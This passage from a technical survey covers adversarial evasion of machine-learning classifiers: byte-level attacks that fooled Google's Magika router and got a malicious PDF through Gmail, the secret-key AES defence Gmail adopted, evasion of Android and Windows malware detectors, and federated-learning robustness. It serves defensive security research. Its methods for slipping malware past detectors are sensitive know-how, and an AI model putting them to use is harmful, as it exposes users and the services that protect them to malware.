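The announcement did not say that Gmail ran exactly the published version. Nasr and colleagues guessed that it did, sent several files through Gmail and saw matching behaviour. The parameters were identical at that time, so a gradient computed on the downloaded copy was also the gradient of the production model, and the researchers could prepare an attack without querying Gmail further.

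Fratantonio and colleagues had warned that attackers might use the open model to find small changes that mislead it, though they added that it might not be easy to do this while keeping the file usable. Several of them, including Fratantonio, then joined Nasr in testing whether such an attack would work on their own system.

### Finding the bytes to change

In a file, a byte that is off by one can be as damaging as any other wrong byte, so the attack on Magika limits how many bytes change and lets each of them take any value:

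$$\max_{x'} \; L(\theta, x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_0 \le k$$

Here $x$ is the 1,536 bytes that Magika takes from the file, $x'$ is the altered version and $y$ is the true file type. The term $\lVert x' - x \rVert_0$ is the number of positions where $x$ and $x'$ differ, and $k$ is the perturbation budget in bytes.

An attacker cannot try every possibility, because there are nearly $10^{26}$ ways to change five of 1,536 bytes. Nasr and colleagues adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method that two of them helped develop in 2023 for finding text that makes language models misbehave. The gradient narrows the search by estimating which positions affect the loss most. Because a byte's actual effect may differ from the estimate, the program then tries other values at those positions, runs the model on each candidate and keeps the one that works best. It repeats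 this until the label changes or the budget runs out. Nasr and colleagues point out that an attacker could also choose the candidates at random.

The test set had 1,130 files, ten from each of Magika's 113 types. In the first experiment, the program could change any of the 1,536 bytes that Magika reads, even if the file would no longer open. More than half of the binary files needed fewer than three changes to be mislabelled. With five changes, Magika mislabelled about 90 per cent of files, and with ten, nearly all. Five bytes are about 0.3 per cent of what Magika reads, and a much smaller part of a file of several megabytes.

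For an attack to work, the victim's computer must open the file with the right program, and that program must be able to read the file and reach the malicious code. Many formats begin with fixed bytes that have to stay as they are. Others store the lengths and positions of their parts, so a careless edit makes the file unreadable. The second experiment therefore changed only "blind spots", bytes that the program opening the file ignores or does not act on, such as comments. Nasr and colleagues found that most common binary formats have room for more than 1,000 blind spots in the first 2,048 bytes.

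The researchers tried this on seven formats: PDF, ZIP, Word, Excel, PNG images, JavaScript and ELF, the format of Linux programs. Changing 13 bytes was enough for 90 per cent success in all seven, and every attack succeeded when more bytes could be changed. Word and Excel files needed the most changes. At ten files per type, the test would have covered only about 70 files. The researchers confirmed that the malicious code still worked in the files used in their Gmail demonstration, but did not check every format exhaustively.

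The number of bytes changed is a better measure of the model's fragility than of the attacker's effort. A change to a photograph has to be small because a person may look at it. Nobody reads the comments inside a PDF, so changing 1,000 bytes there can be as safe for the attacker as changing ten. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this and use the count mainly to compare defences.

### One malicious PDF sent through Gmail

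To test whether misleading Magika was enough to deliver malware, the researchers sent a malicious PDF from one of their own accounts to another, with the Gmail team's permission.

The researchers also had to get past Gmail's other defences. Gmail blocked a file whose name ended in ".exe" before it reached Magika, and it seemed to send any file ending in ".pdf" to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's classification. They therefore removed the ending from the file's name. They also altered the file so that traditional type-detection tools would misidentify it, and chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, so that the signature check would not stop it. Gmail delivered the message, and the attachment opened in the PDF viewer of Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux.

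The result comes from a single PDF that antivirus programs already missed, so Gmail's PDF scanner might have missed it even if Gmail had routed it correctly. The paper does not report the result of sending the same PDF, also without its ending, before changing the bytes. That comparison would have shown how much the misrouting contributed.

The missing file extension would also hinder a real attack. Ubuntu can work out a file's type from its contents, but on another system the attacker might have to persuade the victim to rename the file. The 90 per cent success rate measures how often the attack fooled Magika, not how much malware would have reached Gmail users and run on their computers. The demonstration does show that evading the classifier could be one step in getting malware through a large commercial email service.

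### Private models and surrogate ensembles

The simplest remedy is to stop using the published parameters. Google can retrain Magika from a different random start and keep the new version private, while leaving the old one online. An attacker then has to build adversarial files against surrogate models and rely on them transferring to the private one. Nasr and colleagues assumed that this attacker knows the training method, can collect similar files and has the computing power to train the surrogates. They gathered about 20 million files to simulate such an attacker.

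Retraining made the attack less effective. The researchers prepared adversarial examples on one surrogate and tried them on a separately trained model. With ten bytes changed, 35 per cent succeeded, whereas an attack on the published model would nearly always have worked.

Others had already doubted that secrecy would be enough. Jana and Shmatikov called keeping file-processing logic secret "a weak defense", because they had found dozens of flaws in commercial scanners without access to the source code. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) recommend keeping a machine learning model's parameters secret, but consider this inadequate on its own because attacks made on other models can transfer to it.

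An attacker can improve transfer by using several surrogates, known together as an ensemble. The search then looks for changes that raise the average loss over all $N$ of them:

$$\max_{x'} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} L(\theta_j, x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_0 \le k$$

A change that fools many surrogate networks is more likely to work on the private model too, because it is more likely to exploit something that every network learns from this kind of data. A change that fools only one may exploit an accident of that network's training. As Nasr and colleagues added surrogates, the success rate approached that of a direct attack, and the attack needed fewer bytes to reach a given success rate.

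Image classifiers show the same pattern. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, used up to 64 surrogates to make classifiers misclassify a picture as a chosen object. The success rate grew with the logarithm of the number of surrogates, so every doubling added about the same number of percentage points. With surrogates of a different kind, their images also fooled GPT-4o, whose parameters OpenAI keeps secret, more than 90 per cent of the time. Averaging the gradients of many models did not work because the gradients pointed in different directions and cancelled out, so Liu and colleagues needed a method that looks for changes that work across the models.

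Nasr and colleagues next tried making the private model differ more from the public one. Changing its architecture reduced transfer from a single surrogate, but using a varied set of surrogates restored some of it. They also shifted the three file segments that the private model reads by up to a few hundred bytes and kept the positions secret. This made single surrogates much less useful, but the number of plausible positions is limited. An attacker who trained up to 4,096 surrogates with different guesses at the positions could succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. An attacker who first sent test files to narrow down the positions needed fewer surrogates.

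The researchers also tried adversarial training. They trained private models on files altered to fool the public one, with limits of 5, 10 and 15 altered bytes. Each model resisted changes up to roughly the limit used in its training, but attacks that altered more bytes almost always succeeded. Accuracy on unaltered files fell from 99 per cent to 97 per cent with the 10-byte limit and below 90 per cent with the 15-byte one. The same two-point drop on Gmail's traffic would mean 2 billion more wrong labels for every 100 billion files.

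Sitawarin and colleagues had more success with a related approach on images. They trained a model to resist adversarial examples transferred from a few varied public models. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it classified 62 per cent of images correctly under the strongest transfer attack, compared with 36 per cent for the best model from ordinary adversarial training. Its accuracy on unaltered images was only about two percentage points below that of an undefended model. But they assumed that the attacker could use only public models and could not train any, whereas the attacker in the Magika study can train hundreds.

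The last of these attempts changed the public model instead. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied companies that release a small version of a private model, and found that the release helps attackers because the two models have similar gradients. Their remedy, "similarity unpairing", trains the public model further with a penalty for similarity to the private one. In one test, it raised the number of queries an attacker needed from about 46 to 842 and lowered the success rate from 100 to 80 per cent. For Magika, it reduced the transfer of attacks from the published model with little loss of accuracy. An attacker who knew the method could again train several unpaired surrogates and recover most of the success.

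### The defence that Gmail adopted

All these private models read the file's bytes in a form that an attacker could reproduce or guess. The defence Google deployed encrypts the bytes with a secret key before they reach the network, which is trained on encrypted files.

It uses part of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher that works on blocks of 16 bytes. Magika's 1,536 bytes make 96 blocks. AES processes each block in a series of rounds. A standard round replaces every byte according to a fixed table, rearranges the bytes, mixes them in groups of four and combines the result with material from the key. Changing one byte of the file therefore changes four bytes of its block after one round and all 16 after two, in a way that depends on the key.

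The full cipher has at least ten rounds and would destroy the patterns the network needs. Accuracy fell sharply as the researchers added rounds, so the deployed version uses only one. They also encrypt each block separately so that identical blocks give identical results. The characteristic opening of a format, for instance, still encrypts to the same bytes from one file to the next. Accuracy fell when they used a mode that makes each encrypted block depend on the blocks before it.

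The single round of AES is meant to make the attacker's surrogates respond to changes differently from the private model. An attacker can train a surrogate with another key, and it may identify file types just as well, but a given edit to the file produces different encrypted bytes in the two systems, so the surrogate's gradient is a poor guide to the private model. Adding surrogates helps the attacker much less than it did with the shifted segments, because there are far too many possible keys to cover. One round of AES would be far too weak to protect a message, but here the attacker sees only how the system treats the file, not the encrypted bytes.

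Nasr and colleagues trained 512 surrogate models with different keys and searched for changes that fooled all of them at once. Even with these resources, the attack had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20 per cent of the time.

| Production model | Models the attacker uses | Bytes changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same parameters as the published Magika | The published Magika | 5 | About 90% |
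| Retrained from a new random start | One surrogate | 10 | 35% |
| Retrained with one round of AES and a secret key | 512 surrogates with other keys | 50 | 20% |

Some of the remaining successes may have nothing to do with transfer. Changing many bytes at random also causes the private model to make mistakes, and most formats have room for far more than 50 changes. An attacker can also send more than one file. If each file had an independent 20 per cent chance of being misrouted, the chance of misrouting at least one of ten would be 89 per cent. Real attempts would not be independent, however, and Sitawarin and colleagues argue that in malware detection a failed attempt can expose the attacker immediately.

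*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) had already used a secret key to defend image classifiers. As in cryptography, the method is public and only the key is secret, and the owner can replace the key by retraining the model. *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (2023) recommends a separate key for every model, so that adversarial examples made for one compromised model do not transfer to the others.

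The defence fails if the attacker obtains both the key and the weights, or can send enough queries to search for a weakness directly. Google can keep both on its own servers, whereas clients in federated learning hold the weights by design. Nasr and colleagues say that examples made on unrelated models might still work. They aimed to ensure that attackers no longer gain an advantage from the published Magika, and that the router is no longer the weakest part of the system. They also doubt that the method would suit every task. File types differ so much that a network can still tell them apart after one round of encryption, but it may not be able to detect subtler patterns.

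Encryption adds less than a microsecond per file, and Gmail now uses it. According to Nasr and colleagues, none of the attacks in their paper still works against the deployed system. They published the code for the defence but withheld the attack code. They argue that publishing Magika had benefits as well as risks, because researchers could study a real system and improve it.

Google has continued to publish the model, and *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) presented a version that recognises more than 200 file types. According to Magika's project page, Google still uses it to route files from Gmail, Drive and Safe Browsing.

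## Malware detectors attacked without access to the model

Anyone could download Magika, but companies that sell malware detectors usually keep their models private. An attacker can still submit a file and see whether the detector blocks it. An attack that uses only this result is called label-only. The altered program must also still run and do its harmful work, a requirement that doesn't arise with photographs.

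### Why a program is harder to alter than an image

An image classifier reads pixels, so any change the attacker computes for its input is also a change to the picture. Most malware detectors first reduce a program to a list of features. For an Android app, these include the permissions it requests and its API calls, which are requests to the operating system to do something such as open a file. Each feature is 1 if the app has it and 0 if it doesn't. If $z$ is the program, $g$ extracts its features and $f$ is the detector, the attacker needs a change $T$ such that

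$$f\big(g(T(z))\big) = \text{benign}, \qquad T \in \mathcal{T}$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ contains only the changes that leave the malware working. A gradient can show which features would mislead $f$, but nobody can run $g$ backwards to get a program from a list of features, and there may be no working program with that list. Researchers call this the inverse mapping problem.

Most attacks only change features from 0 to 1, by adding code or a permission request, because changing a 1 to a 0 may mean removing something the malware needs.

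Fabio Pierazzi and colleagues formalised these limits in 2020. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) restates them as four conditions. The attacker must be able to make the change in practice, and the program must keep its malicious behaviour. The program should also look realistic to a person who inspects it, and the change should survive any processing before classification. A common way to meet these conditions on Android is to copy self-contained pieces of code, called gadgets, from harmless apps into the malware. Since nothing is removed, researchers generally assume that the original behaviour survives.

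### Learning to evade from verdicts alone

McFadden and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards, to decide which gadgets to add. At each step, the learned policy (a rule for choosing the next action) uses the app's current features to decide whether to add a gadget or submit the app to the detector. Evasion adds 100 points, while each gadget and each failed submission subtracts one, which favors attacks that need few changes and few queries. An attempt that succeeds after six gadgets and one failed submission scores 93 points.

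Lowd and Meek's spammer needed thousands of queries to find good words. REPLICANT avoids this by first training on a surrogate for 25,000 attempts. It can then query the target up to 20 times for each app, and receives only a "malicious" or "benign" verdict each time.

The experiments used 224,965 apps published on Google Play from 2021 to 2024, about a tenth of them malware. The researchers trained surrogates and targets on separate data, using seven kinds of detector and three feature sets, which ranged from 379 to 11,912 features. They paired every surrogate with every target across two training years, for a total of 1,764 combinations.

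On average, 78.8 per cent of the malware evaded the target, after 7.4 queries per app. When the surrogate had the same design and features as the target, the success rate was 96.6 per cent. It was still 73.0 per cent when the design, features and training year all differed.

The policy transferred much better than the adversarial examples it produced. When McFadden and colleagues generated examples on the surrogate and presented them unchanged to the target, 43.3 per cent succeeded. Such an example fails if the two models' decision boundaries differ too much, but the policy can keep adding gadgets after each failure. Its success rate passed that of the unchanged examples within three queries on average.

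Much of the success came from the gadgets themselves. A version that added harmless code at random evaded detection 59.4 per cent of the time, and learning raised that by about 19 percentage points. Under the same conditions, the best earlier attack on Android detectors succeeded 65.2 per cent of the time, and the best of five Windows attacks that the researchers adapted to Android succeeded 73.2 per cent of the time.

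Even without the attack, the detectors trained on apps from 2021 missed 64 per cent of the malware from 2022. The attack was tested only on malware that every detector had caught, so these misses do not inflate the 78.8 per cent, but they show how quickly such detectors become outdated. McFadden and colleagues calculated each gadget's effect on the features and do not report running any altered app, so the 78.8 per cent measures evasion by apps that should work in principle.

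Seeing the detector's confidence scores helped the attack surprisingly little. In a test covering three years of malware, the label-only attack evaded undefended detectors 94 per cent of the time on average, compared with 99.9 per cent for a version that could see the scores. A client of a federated malware detector would be able to see them too, but these results suggest that an outsider with a good surrogate could evade the detector almost as often.

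### Using the attack to harden detectors

McFadden and colleagues also used their attack for adversarial training. In each of 15 rounds, they trained a new policy against the detector with full access to its scores, then added every successful adversarial example to the training data. They compared this with adversarial training based on the best earlier Android attack, which greedily picks the gadgets that lower the malware score most.

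Against detectors hardened with REPLICANT, new policies succeeded 9.9 per cent of the time and the greedy attack 16.3 per cent. Against detectors hardened with the greedy attack, the rates were 62.4 and 35.6 per cent. McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to the greedy attack's reuse of a few gadgets, whereas a policy still in training tries many combinations, so the detector learns to resist more of them.

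This protection made the detectors less accurate at first, lowering their average F1 score in the first month of testing from 80.4 to 74.8 per cent. It also depended heavily on the defender knowing which gadgets the attacker had. Against detectors hardened using half the gadgets, new policies limited to that half succeeded only 8.7 per cent of the time, but success rose to 91.3 per cent once the attacker could use all the gadgets. Magika's adversarial training similarly failed once the attacker changed more bytes than the training had allowed for.

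Retraining a hardened detector each month with 400 newly labelled apps helped it recognise new malware, but raised the attack's average success rate from almost zero to about 20 per cent. Adding new adversarial examples to each update kept the success rate below 1 per cent with little loss of accuracy. However, the attack policies in this test stayed fixed for three years while the detectors changed, and real attackers would probably adapt.

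The examples also need correct labels. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) added altered malware labelled as harmless to a detector's training data. When these files made up 0.5 per cent of the data, the evasion rate against the retrained detector rose from 26.1 to 92.8 per cent. A defender who collects files that evaded detection could accidentally poison the training data in the same way.

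### Adding imports to Windows programs

A Windows program contains a table of the system functions it imports, and many detectors use this table as evidence of what the program does. An attacker can add entries to the table without removing any. In *Learning to Look Benign*, Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026) tested how many additions would make malware look harmless.

The dataset contained 3,799 Windows executables, of which 678 were malware and the rest belonged to five categories of ordinary software, such as office tools and multimedia programs. The detector combined four classifiers, and its only input was which of 2,713 functions a program imported. Before the attack, it detected 87.5 per cent of the malware in the test data.

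For each malicious program, the researchers identified the category of harmless software it most resembled. A neural network then chose imports that would make the program resemble that category more closely. The researchers compared these choices with the category's most common imports and with random imports.

| Imports added | Malware caught: chosen by the network | Malware caught: most common in the category | Malware caught: random |
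|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 84% | 87% |
| 20 | 30% | 69% | 87% |
| 50 | 5% | 50% | 85% |

With 20 additions, 99 per cent of the malware that evaded detection was also assigned to the intended category. The results are averages of 20 runs, which varied considerably. At 20 additions, the standard deviation was 18 percentage points, and each run tested only about 100 malicious programs.

Random imports barely helped, but random gadgets often worked on Android. One likely reason is that all the gadgets came from harmless apps, while the random imports could include functions typical of malware. The Android attacker could also add more after a failed query.

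Dautartas and colleagues call their attack grey-box because the attacker knows the features and has suitable training data but does not know the detector's parameters. But they trained the surrogate model on the detector's probabilities for all the training files, and tuned the attack by measuring how well it fooled the detector. An attacker who saw only the detector's verdicts would have much less information, and they leave that case open.

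### What a VirusTotal result shows

Dautartas and colleagues tested the attack on real products by adding 50 imports to each of ten malicious files and submitting the files to VirusTotal, which scans files with about 70 antivirus engines. The average number of engines that flagged a file fell from 48.7 to 22.3, and the average reduction per file was 54.5 per cent. At least 12 engines still flagged each altered file.

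This shows that the changes affected commercial engines as they run on VirusTotal, but the same files might not get past the full products on a customer's computer. Košťál and Jureček note that the engines may use different settings on VirusTotal, for instance without the cloud service that runs suspicious files and watches what they do. The full product could still stop a file that evades such an engine when the file starts to run.

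Counting engines also gives weak and strong products equal weight. Košťál and Jureček altered tens of thousands of malicious files with several existing tools. In the larger of their two collections, 98.4 per cent of the files that a standard research detector had caught evaded it once altered. On VirusTotal, some engines were very vulnerable, but most of the ten products they chose for their high ratings in an independent test resisted well.

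A lower detection count also does not prove that the attack's choices caused the drop. Košťál and Jureček describe an earlier attack that used reinforcement learning and reduced the median number of detections from 54 of 65 engines to 26. Random changes reduced it further, to 16. In another study, a learned policy evaded commercial engines 2.3 per cent of the time on average, compared with 11.7 per cent for random changes. Engines that look for exact patterns may miss a file after almost any substantial rewriting.

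Dautartas and colleagues had to rebuild each file's import table and add two new sections. They did not submit versions with 50 random imports, which would have shown how much of the drop came from the rewriting alone. They designed the changes to keep the malware working but do not report running the altered files, and a VirusTotal scan cannot show whether a program still works.

### Attacking detectors that watch a program run

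A behavioural detector runs a program in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and examines what the program does. In *Tarallo*, Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024) attacked two such detectors, both neural networks that classify the sequence of API calls a program makes. Their system makes the malware carry out extra, harmless calls as it runs, because adding an unused import would not add a call to this sequence.

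The method adapts FGSM to sequences. It uses the gradient to find where an extra call would affect the detector most, then chooses a call from a list of safe ones. In a white-box test that changed only the recorded sequences, it needed 27 extra calls on average, compared with 202 for an earlier method.

Changing the program itself was harder because malware can behave differently each time it runs. Its calls can depend on the network, timing or deliberate randomness, so calls inserted to suit one run may be in the wrong places in the next. Digregorio and colleagues recorded five runs of each program. They tried preparing the attack on the longest recording and, separately, looking for additions that worked on all five recordings at once. They then ran each altered program five more times.

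In the study's best white-box result, 72 of 73 runs (99 per cent) evaded detection, but those runs involved programs with only a few safe calls available and a tight limit on additions. With the same limit and no restriction on the number of safe calls, the method that used all the recordings evaded detection in 87 per cent of 723 runs.

In the black-box test, the researchers prepared the attack on one detector and tried it on the other without sending any queries. Between 47 and 63 per cent of runs evaded detection, depending on the method and the detector's threshold. However, the target detector could not reliably recognise even the original malware at its recommended threshold, so the researchers made it more sensitive. It then wrongly flagged between 10 and 33 per cent of harmless programs, a rate few people would tolerate from an antivirus product.

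Digregorio and colleagues judged that 89 per cent of the altered malware still worked. They counted a program as working if every call that appeared in all runs of the original also appeared in at least one run of the altered version. They consider this figure a lower bound, because behaviour can vary by chance. But the check could also pass a program that did its full work in only one run out of five.

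### Finding the bytes that decide a verdict

Commercial antivirus products combine machine learning with other methods, including searches for byte patterns found in known malware. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Black Box*, tried to find which bytes affected the verdicts of ten commercial products and the open-source ClamAV. They repeatedly masked parts of malicious files and rescanned them to see when the verdict changed, using about 67 scans per file. On average across the products, 93 per cent of the files had fewer than 20 decisive bytes.

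The researchers used these results to train a surrogate for each product to predict the decisive regions of new files. They then disguised those regions in the stored file and had the program restore them when it ran. The altered malware evaded the products 83.8 per cent of the time. Two existing methods that did not locate the decisive regions succeeded 9.4 and 20.9 per cent of the time. However, these methods were guided by the surrogates' outputs and might have done better with direct access to the products.

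The difference shows a limit of attacks that only add harmless content. In a spam filter that adds up word weights, enough good words can outweigh the bad ones. A pattern search doesn't weigh harmless content against malicious content, so it still finds the malicious bytes however much harmless content surrounds them.

Yang and colleagues also used the surrogates to cause false alarms. When they inserted predicted regions into harmless programs, nine of the 11 products flagged some of the programs as malware, and the average success rate across those nine was 81 per cent. An attacker could use this to make a product block legitimate software. Updates gave limited protection. On the seven products that the researchers could follow, the evasion rate fell by only about seven percentage points over seven months.

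All these tests used static scans, which examine a file without running it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that behavioural or cloud analysis might still catch the altered malware. They also checked a separate group of 48 altered files, and 44 still worked.

### Comparing the attackers' access

| Attack | What the attacker had | Queries to the target | Altered programs run? | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
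| Gadgets added to Android apps | Verdicts and a surrogate | Up to 20 per app | None reported | 78.8% of apps |
| 20 imports added to Windows programs | The features, training data and detector's probabilities | Probabilities for about 2,700 files, plus tuning | None reported | 70% of programs |
| Calls added at runtime, black-box test | A different detector that also reads API calls | None | Yes, five times each | 47–63% of runs |
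| Decisive bytes disguised | Verdicts from a product installed locally | About 67 per file used to build the surrogate | A separate set of 48 | 83.8% of files |

The success rates cannot be used to rank the attacks, because the targets and definitions of success differed. The number of queries an attacker can make also depends on where the detector runs. One of Yang and colleagues' surrogates was trained on roughly 100,000 malicious files, which would require about 6.7 million scans at 67 scans each. That is feasible with a product on the attacker's own computer, where most of the products tested set no strict limit on scans. A remote service such as Gmail can count submissions and block the sender, so REPLICANT's limit of 20 queries is closer to what an attacker would face there.

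## The same classifier trained centrally and federally, then attacked

The spam filters, Magika and the malware detectors all learned from data that their developers had gathered in one place. Enthoven and Al-Ars claim that federated training would have made little difference. The formulas for FGSM and PGD partly support this claim, because they use only the finished model, the input and its label. If two models have the same design and parameters, an adversarial example that fools one also fools the other.

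Federated training can therefore change a model's resistance to evasion only by changing its parameters, and in one special case it leaves them unchanged.

### When FedAvg and central training give the same model

McMahan and colleagues built FedAvg up from this special case. Let $F_k(w)$ be the average loss on the $n_k$ examples of client $k$. The average loss over all $n$ examples is then

$$f(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w)$$

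Suppose that all $K$ clients take part in every round. Each starts from the global model $w_t$ and takes one gradient step of size $\eta$, using all its data at once. Client $k$ returns

$$w_{t+1}^{k} = w_t - \eta \nabla F_k(w_t)$$

and the server averages the results:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\big(w_t - \eta \nabla F_k(w_t)\big) = w_t - \eta \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n} \nabla F_k(w_t) = w_t - \eta \nabla f(w_t)$$

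The weights $n_k/n$ add up to one, so the first term is still $w_t$. The gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients, which gives the last step of the derivation. The result is the same gradient step that a central developer would take with all the data on one computer. If central and federated training start from the same parameters, their parameters match after the first round, and so after every later one. The finished models are identical apart from rounding errors, and so are their robust accuracies under any attack.

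The derivation doesn't require the clients' data to be alike. One client could hold only spam and another only legitimate mail, and the average would still equal the central step. But training this way needs a round of communication for every step, which is slow when the clients are phones. FedAvg saves rounds by letting each client take many steps before it sends an update, and the federated and central models then begin to differ.

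### Several local steps on different data

Here is an invented example with one parameter and two clients of equal size. Client A has the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2$, which is lowest at 0. Client B has the loss $\tfrac{3}{2}(w-1)^2$, which is lowest at 1 and rises three times as steeply. Their average loss is lowest at 0.75, where central training ends. With a step size of 0.1, FedAvg also ends at 0.75 if each client takes one step per round. With two steps per round it settles at 0.73, and with ten at 0.60. If the clients take so many steps that each reaches its own lowest point, the server averages 0 and 1 and gets 0.5.

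*SCAFFOLD* (2019) calls this effect client drift and proposes a correction for it. Each client moves towards the parameters that suit its own data, and the average of those parameters is generally not the best model for all clients.

Mangold, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging's Bias and Federated Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation*, put a limit on the resulting error. If every client computes exact gradients and takes $H$ steps per round, the distance between the point $\bar{w}$ where FedAvg settles and the central optimum $w^\star$ satisfies

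$$\lVert \bar{w} - w^\star \rVert \le \eta\,(H-1)\,\frac{L\,\zeta}{\mu}$$

Here $\zeta$ measures how much the clients' gradients disagree at $w^\star$, while $L$ and $\mu$ are upper and lower limits on the loss's curvature. The error disappears when $H = 1$, as in the derivation above, or when the clients' gradients agree. Training on random batches generally adds a second error, even when all clients have similar data. These results hold for bowl-shaped losses with a single lowest point, which neural networks don't have.

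Drift does not always lead to a different classifier. In *Effectiveness of Distributed Gradient Descent with Local Steps for Overparameterized Models*, Zhu, Vardhan and Mazumdar (2024) studied linear classifiers trained on examples that a flat boundary can separate perfectly. They proved that the weight vector approaches the same direction under FedAvg as under central training, however many local steps the clients take, provided that the step size is small enough for that number. In their model, this direction alone determines the label an input gets and the signs that FGSM uses. A federated linear filter of this kind would therefore eventually have the same weaknesses as a central one. This may take a long time, because the difference in direction shrinks only with the logarithm of the total number of steps.

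Neither proof covers the networks that attackers face in practice.

### Robust accuracy when clean accuracy is equal

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*, trained ordinary classifiers centrally and federally on six image datasets and attacked them with 40 steps of PGD. They concluded that federated models are as fragile as central ones, because accuracy under attack fell to zero for both. Accuracy on clean images was lower for the federated models. On CIFAR-10, for instance, it was 85.8 per cent, against 94.3 for the central model. The test confirms that federated training gives no protection against a strong white-box attack, but it is too severe to show whether one kind of model is somewhat weaker than the other.

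Li, Gao and Wang (2023) made a finer comparison in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*. They split CIFAR-10 randomly and equally among 100 clients, ten of which trained in each round. Their main network was ResNet50, a common image classifier, and they repeated the tests on a much smaller network. They attacked with ten-step PGD and a budget of 8/255, meaning each pixel could change by up to eight of 255 brightness levels. The budget was 2/255 on ImageNet200, a larger collection of photographs.

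The centrally trained models usually classified ordinary images more accurately than the federated ones, which gave them an initial advantage under attack. Li and colleagues therefore stopped both kinds of training early, at about the same accuracy on ordinary images. They also reported results after full training.

| ResNet50 | Point of comparison | Central: clean / robust accuracy | Federated: clean / robust accuracy |
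|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | Stopped early | 90.20% / 0.01% | 90.29% / 0.05% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | Trained in full | 95.24% / 0.40% | 92.31% / 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | Stopped early | 81.23% / 23.27% | 80.05% / 36.44% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | Trained in full | 89.46% / 46.09% | 81.05% / 39.11% |
| ImageNet200, ordinary training | Stopped early | 55.05% / 3.68% | 55.03% / 13.42% |
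| ImageNet200, ordinary training | Trained in full | 65.79% / 8.41% | 60.59% / 15.68% |
| ImageNet200, adversarial training | Stopped early | 50.04% / 31.20% | 50.18% / 38.31% |
| ImageNet200, adversarial training | Trained in full | 55.59% / 32.84% | 54.92% / 41.13% |

Li and colleagues conclude that federated models are more robust when clean accuracy is comparable. For ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the difference has no practical meaning, because an attacker with the model's parameters causes both networks to misclassify images almost every time. The test set has 10,000 images, so 0.01 per cent is one image and 0.05 per cent is five.

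With adversarial training, the federated model led by 13 percentage points when training stopped early, but full training reversed the order. The central model's robust accuracy rose from 23 to 46 per cent, while the federated model's rose only from 36 to 39 per cent. At the early stop, the federated model had almost reached its final clean accuracy, whereas the central model was only half-trained and still had eight points to gain. The order also reversed with the smaller network, where the central model's robust accuracy rose from 20.9 to 28.9 per cent and the federated model's fell from 25.5 to 24.4 per cent.

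A developer choosing between the two methods would compare finished models. On CIFAR-10, the central ResNet50 with adversarial training was better than the federated one on both clean and attacked images. On ImageNet200, the federated model was eight points more robust and less accurate on clean images by under one point, so its robustness advantage there did not come from stopping early.

The central and federated models also differed in their training settings. Li and colleagues trained the federated models with a step size of 0.1 and without momentum, a technique that carries part of each step over into the next. They trained the central models with a step size of 0.01 and strong momentum. These settings affect the final parameters, so they may account for some of the difference in robustness. Training a central model with the federated settings would have helped to separate their effect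 from that of the data's location. Differences between clients cannot explain the results in the table, because every client had a random sample of the same data.

### Attacks prepared on the other kind of model

An attacker who doesn't have the target model's parameters has to prepare the attack on a surrogate model. Li and colleagues tested centrally and federally trained surrogates against targets of both kinds, and stopped training each model at matching clean accuracy. They counted only images that both models classified correctly before the attack and that fooled the surrogate once altered. The transfer rate is the share of those images that also fooled the target.

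| Surrogate | Target | ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | Small network, CIFAR-10 | ResNet50, ImageNet200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Central | 91.5% | 68.2% | 83.1% |
| Central | Federated | 71.9% | 56.6% | 54.0% |
| Federated | Central | 97.7% | 71.8% | 86.7% |
| Federated | Federated | 99.8% | 76.3% | 95.6% |

When the attacker used a central surrogate, the federated targets were more robust than the central ones by 12 to 29 percentage points. Attackers with a federated surrogate were the most successful, and they found the federated target easier to attack than the central one. Federated training therefore did not make the model harder to attack in general.

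An attacker can train a federated surrogate alone, with only a dataset, by splitting the data among simulated clients and running FedAvg on one computer. Li and colleagues tested whether this split has to match the target's. They compared surrogates trained on the target's own split with surrogates trained on a different random split, repeated the comparison four times, and found no significant difference in how well attacks transferred.

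### A surrogate trained on a few clients' data

The outsider still needs suitable data, which the clients of a federated system have. Li and colleagues considered clients who behave honestly throughout training, then pool their data to train a surrogate. Their updates are genuine, so the server has nothing to detect. The attack assumes that the clients cannot read the global model directly. Li and colleagues give the example of *Gboard*, Google's phone keyboard, whose users would have to break into the app or decrypt its messages to get the model. Without such protection, a client has white-box access and needs no surrogate.

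Each of the 100 clients had about 500 images. With one client's data, the basic attack on ResNet50 transferred about 3 per cent of the time. With data from 20 clients, the rate was about 90 per cent, higher than the 72 per cent a central surrogate had reached with the whole dataset. In a separate test, the rate was 84 per cent with 30 clients and 69 per cent with all 100.

To explain why more data helped less, Li and colleagues suggest that a surrogate with little data is a poor classifier, with a boundary far from the target's, so at first each added client brings the two closer. Once the surrogate is about as accurate as the target, the remaining difference is that one was trained centrally and the other federally, which more data doesn't change. Their next test supports this. When they trained the surrogate federally on the pooled data, the transfer rate kept rising with the number of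 clients and reached 99 per cent.

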